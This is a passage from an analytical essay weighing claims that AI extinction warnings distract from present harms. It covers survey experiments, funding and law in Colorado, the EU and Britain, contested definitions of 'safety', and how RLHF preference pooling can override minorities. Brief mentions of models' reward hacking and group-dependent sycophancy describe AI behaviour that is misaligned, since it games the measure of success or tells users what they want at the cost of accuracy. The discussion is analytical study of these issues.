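| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If warnings about extinction distracted people from harms such as bias and misinformation, these numbers should be negative, and only one of the seven is. The headlines did raise readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, and both results remained significant after adjustment.

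In Study 2, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten (β = −0.42). The unadjusted P value rounds to zero, and the adjusted value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold. A contrast effect could explain the drop, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring program less serious, which would be close to what the critics fear.

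Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate was slightly positive and, judging from its P value, a fall of more than about 0.2 points would fit the data poorly. But unlike Study 2, it had no British participants, and everyone rated every statement instead of one randomly chosen statement of each kind. It could therefore have missed an effect that was limited to Britain, or that appears only when people judge a harm on its own. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but the title of their article makes the stronger claim that these narratives "do not distract".

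Even after reading about extinction, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because extinction would kill everyone. Perhaps they did not take extinction seriously, or had already given job losses and misinformation the highest ratings on the scale. Either way, we can infer little from these ratings about how people would divide a budget.

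For the same reason, the experiments cannot settle what happens to money or laws. A participant can rate both wrongful arrests and extinction nine out of ten, but funders and legislatures have to choose. Nobody tested the officials, editors and foundation staff who allocate money and legislative time. Reading five headlines once is also limited exposure. The control group had already lived through the open letters of 2023, so the experiments compared people who had been hearing about extinction for a year with people who had just heard a little more. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks, which does force a choice, and measured support for AI regulation in Study 2, but their article concentrates on the three ratings.

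A student project with 82 respondents instead varied which kind of risk people thought about first. Thinking about AI safety first did not lower concern about bias or support for funding research on it, and support for policies against bias was higher (β = 0.23). People who worried more about one kind of risk also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28. With so few respondents, the survey could easily have missed a moderate distraction effect, and the higher support for policies against bias could be due to chance. The results agree with those of the larger experiments but add little to the evidence.

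Ratings also don't show which subjects would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

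Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. If warnings about extinction appeal to the public this little, they have probably not crowded other AI risks out of people's minds. But inequality, a central concern of AI ethics, was also among the weaker themes, so AI ethics may struggle to reach the public partly for reasons unrelated to competition from extinction warnings.

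Each theme had only three messages, so the wording could matter a great deal. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental-health theme, which was neutral without it. The test also took place eleven months before the news coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Trippenbach and his co-authors work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger AI policy. They propose building that demand through concerns about jobs and children, because warnings about extinction do not build it. They accept that AI could cause extinction and want policies that would reduce that risk too. Under this strategy, attention to present harms would help safety advocates get what they want, the reverse of what the distraction argument describes. Critics might still object that the campaigners could lose interest in workers and children once they had their law on catastrophic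 risk.

### Attention and money

Online searches give a rough measure of public attention outside surveys. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the open letters and the first international AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. A present harm therefore seems to have raised more interest in regulation than the extinction statement did.

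This does not show whether interest in extinction reduces interest in other subjects. In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side tried to find out by analyzing Google searches since January 2022. But public interest in AI as a whole grew after ChatGPT appeared, so searches for extinction and for algorithmic bias could rise together even if interest in one reduced interest in the other.

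The analysis dealt with this by assuming a simple causal model. In this model, general interest in AI affects interest in both existential risk and a given present harm, and interest in existential risk may also affect interest in that harm. The model assumes that all other influences on each kind of interest are independent of one another. If they are, one can hold general interest in AI constant and see whether searches for the harm fall when searches for existential risk rise.

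Most effects were too small to tell apart from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 62nd percentiles. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, rose by 0.3, and searches for Emily Bender by 0.4. The author concluded that copyright was the only present harm that might have lost attention. But by the same standard, the search topic "AI ethics" was a second exception, with a small negative effect of −0.1 (95 percent interval from −0.24 to −0.02).

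The author admits that the model is not accurate, because other influences probably affect several of these topics at once. For example, newspapers covering the extinction statement also asked critics such as Bender for comment, so the same articles could have led readers to search for both. Searches for Bender also don't necessarily reflect interest in issues such as wage theft. The author found that Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who writes sceptically about AI, all gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the extinction warnings or soon after. The controversy made them better known, but perhaps mainly as people who respond to claims about extinction, which is compatible with Bender's complaint about whom interviewers treat as experts.

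The grants in the same analysis are easier to interpret. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. The MacArthur Foundation increased its two-year grant to another such organisation, AI for the People, from $200,000 to $350,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period.

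These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for the best-known AI ethics organisations, but not a slower effect, because foundations take months to decide on grants and may have begun considering these before May 2023. Smaller groups may have found it harder to raise money. Funding could also have grown faster without the warnings about extinction.

Comparing the two fields' total budgets would show which is richer, but not whether either took money from the other. A better test would be to track donors who support both fields, or who switched between them, and find out what they would otherwise have funded. Government research agencies would be worth including because they often have a fixed budget and must turn down one proposal to accept another.

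### Laws and institutions

Legal protection against present harms was already weak before the risk of extinction became a major public subject. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues examined 200 sets of AI guidelines and recommendations from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, almost two-thirds of which dated from 2017 to 2019. The researchers classified 47 percent as dealing only with short-term problems such as discrimination and privacy, and 2 percent as dealing only with long-term problems such as superintelligence. The other half covered both, a category they defined broadly enough to include job losses and environmental damage.

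Only 4.5 percent of the documents proposed legally binding rules, partly because the researchers searched for guidelines, which are usually voluntary. Even among documents issued by governments, the figure was 18.7 percent. For years, while discrimination and privacy dominated the discussion, governments mostly responded with recommendations. Warnings about extinction cannot explain that period, so anyone who blames the warnings for the lack of law since 2023 has to show that they made an existing reluctance worse.

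Colorado is the clearest American example of a state that passed a law against AI discrimination and then weakened it. Its 2024 act gave developers and users of AI a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis stated reservations when he signed it and asked the legislature to revisit it. Employers objected to the act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, which National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) calls "onerous". Attempts to amend the act failed in 2025, but it had not taken effect by spring 2026.

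On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI act. The federal government asked to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) said the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, said that laws forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

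Legislators introduced a replacement four days after the court order. It went through both chambers in under two weeks, with a final vote of 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May. EPIC (2026), a group that campaigns for privacy rights, objected that it removed the duty of care and the requirement for risk-management programmes. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated technology that materially influences an important decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out what a person can do after an adverse decision:

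- receive a plain-language explanation of the technology's role within 30 days;
- ask for the personal data it used and correct factual errors;
- request a meaningful human review.

These rights are useful, and they extend to employees and job applicants, whom Colorado's privacy law mostly leaves out. But they leave much of the work to the person the system rejected. An applicant can ask for a review of her own case without learning that the software rejects women more often than men. The 2024 act required companies to look for such patterns themselves. People also cannot sue under the new act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

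Even this narrower version is unsettled. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general still has to write some of the rules and will hold a hearing on them on 26 October. The xAI lawsuit also continues (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

The known pressure on Colorado came from employers, an AI company and a federal administration that objects to fairness rules on principle. All of them would have had the same reasons if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The Justice Department's main complaint was about race and sex discrimination law. One of its officials did say that success in "the AI race" depends on removing barriers, and a critic might argue that talk of all-powerful AI encourages governments to race for it, but governments can also want to win for money or military advantage.

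The federal campaign also extends beyond fairness rules. The law firm Proskauer (2026) links the intervention to President Trump's Executive Order 14365, which sets out how the federal government will discourage and challenge state AI laws. State laws on catastrophic risk could face similar opposition.

Some of those laws have nevertheless passed. California enacted one in 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's weakened law. That coincidence suggests that lawmakers now give priority to catastrophic risk, though other states have legislated on present harms in the same period. An Illinois amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, covering AI in employment, took effect in January 2026, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. Since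 1 October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part.

Counting laws would not show whether distraction occurred, because laws differ so much in strength. Better evidence would be a legislature that dropped a fairness bill to make time for a catastrophic-risk bill, or sponsors who moved from one to the other. Colorado is not such a case, because its legislators returned to the discrimination law repeatedly over two years. The law lost its strongest provisions even though it had plenty of their attention.

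The European Union's record is similarly mixed. Its AI Act places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit assessment and policing. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed those duties, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The delay affects many of the people AI ethics wants to protect. But the same law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so European lawmakers had not lost interest in present harms. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus to simplify regulation and reduce its cost to businesses, which explains the delay more directly than concern about extinction does.

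The critics have a better case in Britain, whose government hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. Of the summit's four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This is partly reasonable, because an out-of-control AI would be a problem for every country at once. Still, a new and prestigious forum devoted most of its discussion of risks to the main concerns of AI safety.

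That month the government also set up the AI Safety Institute, the first such state-backed body. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would instead study the most serious risks and gain a new team working on criminal misuse. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that these risks included chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

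These examples make it hard to treat the change as a simple victory for AI safety over AI ethics, because they include present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse but not loss of control over AI. Fortune (2025) asked the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, why it no longer focused on societal risks or on future AI getting out of control. If Fortune's reading is right, the announcement played down a central concern of AI safety as well as one of AI ethics.

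Critics at the time mostly blamed national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told The Independent that the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety'" towards security (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, pointed to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory (AI Now, 2025). Economic policy may also have mattered. DSIT, the department responsible for the AI Security Institute, presented the "reset" as following from a plan to use AI for national renewal (DSIT, 2025).

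It is less clear how much the institute gave up. Kyle insisted that its work would not change, and Hogarth told UKAuthority that it had focused on security "from the start". But Birtwistle said the government had previously committed to tackling the abandoned risks through the institute. If Hogarth is right, the new name changed little, but the institute must have given bias a low priority since 2023, when concern about extinction was shaping the summit and the institute's original purpose. His defence of the 2025 decision therefore makes it more plausible that safety advocacy contributed to the earlier decision to give bias a low priority.

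Even so, one would need to know what the government would have done otherwise. It might have built an institute to test AI for discrimination, or nothing. One way to check is to see whether the bodies that the organisers said would deal with bias received new staff or powers after 2023. If they didn't, people facing discrimination lost out when the government divided up the work, but if they did, the institute's narrow remit matters less.

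### Testing the other two claims

All of this evidence concerns the causal claim. The surveys mostly count against the part about public concern. The search and grant data rule out a collapse in attention and money, but not a smaller loss. Other causes explain what happened to legislation in Colorado and the EU better than distraction does. The British summit and institute are the best support for the causal claim, but only for how one government divided its effort.

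None of this evidence tests the opportunity-cost claim. For instance, Ford's larger grant to the Algorithmic Justice League does not show whether the money does more good there than it would in alignment research.

The accountability claim is also untested, although it would be easy to test by adding a question to an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's. In their capability question, they asked whether "AI will cause" a problem, which already presents AI as the responsible party. In a follow-up, researchers could describe a hiring program that rejects qualified women and ask whether the employer, the developer or nobody should compensate them. If people who had just read about AI escaping human control were more likely to answer "nobody", that would support the critics.

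## Who is protected when a system is called safe

When the British government decided that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, it also decided what "safety" covers. Critics in AI ethics object that a system can be called safe even though its failures harm a few people, and that an aligned system can serve whoever controls it at everyone else's expense. Both objections could hold even if warnings about extinction never took money or attention from other work, so evidence about whether they did cannot settle either one.

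### What an average leaves out

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1 percent of its users. The rate might be 0.5 percent for nine tenths of them and 5.5 percent for the remaining tenth. A person in the smaller group is then eleven times as likely to get dangerous advice, and that tenth of users suffers 55 percent of the failures. The developer would report the same 1 percent if everyone faced an equal risk. A new version that lowered the majority's rate to 0.2 percent and raised the minority's to 7 percent would look like an improvement, because the average would fall to 0.88 percent.

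*Gender Shades* found this kind of pattern in face analysis. The obvious remedy is to report failures for each group, but that only works if the developer knows which groups to compare and tests enough people in each. In a test of 1,000 users, a group that makes up 1 percent of the sample has ten people. If the system's true failure rate for that group is 5.5 percent, there is a 57 percent chance that the test finds no failures among them.

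The same answer can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put common questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked people with professional experience in those fields to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on debt, illness, isolation and similar problems. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of these clients.

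The same answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients. Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the client to each question, to test whether chatbots would give better advice to people who described their circumstances. Neither the facts users said they would disclose nor those the professionals considered most relevant closed the gap.

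The size of the gap is uncertain, because nobody checked o3's scores against a large set of human ratings. A model told that a user is poor, ill and alone may mark down any advice, even advice a doctor would approve. Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the result more than the numbers. Still, an evaluator who knows nothing about a diabetic user cannot tell that advising them to fast for two days is dangerous.

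### Safety on whose terms

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked in the journal *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes their claim that unchecked digital technologies serve "power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy". In their view, making AI safe includes reducing the risks to rights, justice and democracy. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar calls the alternative a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. Under this approach, a safety test of a hiring program would also cover how the employer uses its scores and what a rejected applicant can do.

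Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety broadly as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They expect many safety researchers to accept this definition when asked, but argue that in practice the field treats bias, privacy and private concentration of power as marginal and describes its goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. The difference matters because a field's boundaries help determine who receives its grants and whom governments consult as its experts.

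Some people in AI safety want to keep the term "AI safety" narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects that need different names. He also suspected that bias researchers wanted to broaden the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Albergotti compared a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety regulator that also had to deal with discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He feared that political fights over diversity would spread to work on bioweapons. His fear had some basis, since the Justice Department later attacked Colorado's fairness law.

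Nelson replied that the broad meaning came first, in the work of academics and company trust-and-safety teams, and that Britain's institute had narrowed it. Which meaning came first does not settle which works better. Yudkowsky is right that the two problems call for different skills, but that justifies separate teams within one field, just as cardiologists and psychiatrists both practise medicine. However, the broad definition gives a regulator no guidance on how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a common injustice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, but that does not settle how to weigh the two.

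In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, makes the stronger claim that a narrow idea of safety can help harmful systems survive. His example is a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons linked to her race or sex. The program has no bug and nobody has hacked it, so neither quality control nor security testing finds a fault. The applicant cannot prove discrimination if the system gives no reasons, and the safety initiatives of 2023 did not require systems to give them. Companies could therefore present such a system as "safe AI". He fears that this would give a veneer of safety to structural harm, which arises from the ordinary working of institutions, and make it seem normal.

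He shows convincingly that a safety review can miss discrimination, but has less evidence that calling a system safe makes anyone more tolerant of discrimination. His main example is the EU AI Act. He compares the 2021 draft, which referred to the safety of people, with a 2023 press release that referred to safe AI. The wording changed, but the Act kept its duties on hiring and policing systems. Britain is a better example because it excluded bias from its institute's work. An institute that never tests for discrimination can find a system secure without learning whether it discriminates.

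### The accidents behind the problems

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, test the narrow idea against real failures. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind and the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. This definition excludes harm that the designer expected and accepted. Raji and Dobbe looked for cases that matched three of the five "concrete problems".

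They discuss safe exploration, which means letting a system learn without causing damage, through two fatal car crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at her phone. Uber managers could check what operators did during test drives but rarely did so. American accident investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry whose white side it could not distinguish from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment, but this did not protect him because he had come to rely on the system and did not react.

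Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a lawsuit against Netflix, which had released customers' viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company stood to benefit, while its customers lost privacy. Raji and Dobbe argue that those who control a system can knowingly pursue goals that hurt people with less influence, so such harm is not a well-meaning designer's oversight. They also include harms that occur before a model makes any decision, such as badly paid data labelling and the collection of millions of images of faces without consent.

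The third problem is how to supervise a system when checking its work is expensive. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an advisory system based on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and published studies. Regulators approved a drug for tumours with a certain mutation after a trial of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors then revised their lung cancer guidelines, but Watson did not change its advice based on four cases. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

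Raji and Dobbe picked these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases cannot show how often accidents have social rather than technical causes. The crashes also had both kinds of cause, since a car that had recognised the pedestrian might have stopped. But the cases do show that an available technical fix can fail because nobody has a reason to use it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that affected communities should help set safety requirements and have real ways to object. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) continues the argument in response to the International AI Safety Report.

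### Aligned with whom?

The same objection applies to alignment. An opinion article in Common Dreams asks "aligned with whom?" and points out that a system that perfectly obeys a dictator or a profit-seeking company may be badly misaligned with humanity.

For chatbots, much of the answer depends on how companies collect and combine people's preferences. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows:

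1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one.
2. After many such choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The scores should predict the choices, so an answer that usually wins should score higher than one that usually loses.
3. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

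Most reward models turn scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If A and B are the only two answers, and A wins a share *p* of their comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*).

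Suppose that 90 percent of users slightly prefer answer A, and the other 10 percent, whom A seriously harms, all choose B. The fitted gap is log(0.9 / 0.1) = log 9, or about 2.2 in favour of A. The gap is the same whether the harm is a wasted afternoon or a lost home, because the data record only which answer each person chose. If A benefits each person in the majority by one unit, it does more harm than good overall once it harms each person in the minority by more than nine units, but the training data are the same on either side of that threshold.

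*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves most students a little time but leaves poorer ones without information they need to afford a degree. Feedback from a more representative group of customers would help, but the problem would remain as long as poorer students were a minority.

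Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when people disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled choices, without data on who made each choice, ranks answers by Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for each rival placed below them on a ballot. For the reward model, an answer's count is the average share of comparisons that it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random.

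A Borda count is equivalent to majority rule when there are two answers, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Answer X wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival. Answer Y wins 40 percent against X and 100 percent against Z, an average of 70 percent, so Y gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer X. If the developer removes Z, which nobody ranks first, X wins. A minority can therefore do better or worse depending on which answers the developer includes. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the same rule.

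Comparisons do sometimes reflect how much people have at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores normally rank answers by average benefit if people's preferences vary in the same pattern for every answer. Real choices are also inconsistent, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that people who barely prefer one answer to another will pick almost at random, while people with a lot at stake will choose consistently. If the nearly indifferent 90 percent picked A only 55 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent never did, A would win 49.5 percent of comparisons and narrowly lose.

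This signal is lost, however, when nearly everyone prefers the same answer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting a spelling mistake with removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved answer in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the option with the highest average benefit across a population from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Whitfill and Slocum prove the same for finding the option that best fits a single developer's wishes.

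### Whether control has to come first

Safety researchers can reply that all of this assumes the system does what someone wants. A system that nobody can control will serve neither the majority nor the minority. Critch and Krueger (2020) come close to this argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, where they write that AI could permanently improve human welfare if its benefits are shared fairly, but that nobody would enjoy those benefits if humanity went extinct.

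The reply is a good reason to work on control, but it does not show that fairness can wait, because the first people to control a very powerful system might use it to prevent anyone else from having a say. Critch and Krueger do not treat control and fairness as separate stages either. Their research directions include systems that several people control together, and they suggest that problems of fairness and accountability could become existential once AI has enough influence.

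The control problem also gives safety researchers a reason to care who supplies the goal. Reward hacking sacrifices whatever a system's measure of success omits, and the interests of groups that nobody consulted when choosing the measure are among the most likely to be left out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers behind the Borda result, argued at a Stanford workshop that the formal case for AI safety supports wider participation in building AI, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*.

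### How well the alternatives work

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried to repair the pooling itself by having the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, so that disagreement produces a wide range. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced that figure to 13.4 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. This method helps when a wide range reflects danger to some users, but it would also penalise an accurate answer about a subject on which people merely disagree.

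Gölz and colleagues studied an alternative called Nash learning, which drops the single score and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. They measured how far each method can fall short of the best average benefit. The result depends on a number β, which is higher when people choose more consistently. Nash learning always achieves at least about 2/β of the best average, and no method that learns from one comparison per person can guarantee more. Ordinary RLHF can fall to about 1/β, and exponentially lower if the developer requires the model to stay close to the original. At β = 10, the worst case is roughly a fifth of the best average for Nash learning and at most about a tenth for RLHF.

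These are worst cases, and a minority can still be badly harmed when the average is high. In the 90-to-10 example, Nash learning also picks the harmful answer, because it follows the majority when there are only two answers.

Whitfill and Slocum collected the missing information by asking people how much they would pay to replace a worse answer with a better one. Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgements, each taking roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with a mean squared error 56 percent lower than a model trained on choices alone. Chatbots trained using the amounts also did better on standard preference benchmarks.

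Money is an awkward measure of harm, since poor students cannot offer much for information about grants. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by how much those amounts vary. This reduces the influence of wealth, but it also hides that some people have more at stake in nearly every question. They aim to satisfy only the developer's preference and do not claim to combine different people's preferences fairly.

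Other researchers try to preserve disagreement, an aim known as pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works and distinguishes three goals. A model can present the range of views that people hold, answer as a chosen group would, or give each answer as often as a population does. A model can meet the last goal and still misrepresent the groups within the population. Suppose that 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group favour a policy. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50–50 split.

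For the second goal, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They used Pew Research Center surveys to adapt four small open models to each of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. On test questions where the groups disagreed, the original models gave a group's most common answer 29.1 percent of the time. Naming the group in the prompt raised this to 30.2 percent, and training on tens of thousands of pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 40.6 percent. Training therefore helped, but even the adapted models usually gave a different answer.

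Every group gained, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in all five categories, even though groups within a category received equal amounts of training data. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the difference. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. The wider gaps in education and income could be due to the choice of test questions.

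As a side effect, the training also changed the models' sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy) in different ways for different groups. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises a related problem. A model may represent many views across a population and still give way to each user who pushes back, so nobody meets a view other than their own.

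Zhao and colleagues measured only whether a model gives a group's most popular answer, so someone who disagrees with most of their own group may be served no better than before. Matching a group's opinions also does not necessarily prevent harm to its members. Adapting a chatbot to each user helps when users bear the consequences of the answers they get, but employers are the users of hiring programs, and the applicants affected cannot adjust them.

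### Who chooses the rule

Even with better data, someone would still have to choose how to combine people's interests. Suppose researchers could measure benefit and harm exactly, and the answer that 90 percent of people prefer gives each of them one unit more than the alternative. The table shows which answer each of three rules would select.

| Rule | Each person in the minority loses 5 units | Each person in the minority loses 20 units |
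|---|---|---|
| Most votes | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |
| Highest average benefit | Harmful answer (average +0.4) | Alternative (harmful answer averages −1.1) |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Alternative | Alternative |

The last rule protects the minority most reliably, but it would deny the majority a large benefit to spare a few people a trivial loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving way to whoever has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". For example, a group might report terrible distress at an answer that only tells other people about their rights.

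Wu and Bodhwani point out that protecting minorities, reproducing a population's opinions and helping the worst-off group may each call for different weights. Giving every group equal weight does not avoid the choice, because someone has to define the groups, and splitting one in two doubles its influence without changing anyone's opinions. The experiments can show how well a method carries out a rule but not which rule is fair.

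Companies have let outsiders help with part of this. At the Stanford workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a model trained on a "constitution", a list of principles that members of the public had helped write. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, the model did modestly better on tests of bias than one that followed researchers' principles. Google DeepMind researchers drew up rules with focus groups from marginalised American communities. Workshop participants still asked who determines the norms and how to include norms that serve minorities. In projects like these, the company can decide whom to invite, how to combine their answers and whether the released model will follow them.

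## Whether safety work strengthens the companies it warns about

A company that decides whose views its chatbot reflects has gained some power, even if it consulted the public first. In *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, Kalluri (2020) argued that the main question about any AI system should be how it shifts power. She called "good" and "fair" "infinitely spacious words" that people can stretch to fit anything. According to Kalluri, AI researchers overwhelmingly try to give accurate information to decision makers and do little for the people those decisions affect, who need ways to investigate, contest or even dismantle a system.

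Applied to AI safety, her question is who can do more, and who can do less, because of the field's warnings, research and proposed laws. Good intentions don't settle the matter, since in her view "an indifferent field serves the powerful". *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people tends to concentrate power and decisions "in an engineering elite". A safety researcher who works on making such systems controllable may be helping that elite, though many in the field would prefer that nobody built them yet.

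Critics say that warnings about AI advertise AI companies' products, that the safety field depends on a few donors and on those companies, that safety laws favor the largest firms, and that the field's remedies concentrate power. Each charge can be about effects or motives, and the evidence about effects is much better.

### Danger as advertising

Anyone who warns that a machine could bring down a power grid implies that the machine is very capable. An investor may conclude that it could also do valuable work, and pay more for a share of the company that makes it. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that draws on an industry's hype and adds to it.

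Zeteo, a left-wing news outlet, raised this suspicion about Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. It reported that many people see such forecasts as "backdoor assurances of AI potency" that inflate a bubble before the companies go public. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Zeteo replied that people outside the laboratories cannot tell whether those inside are building a machine that could cause human extinction or committing fraud. This uncertainty is a good reason to let independent inspectors in, but it is not evidence of fraud.

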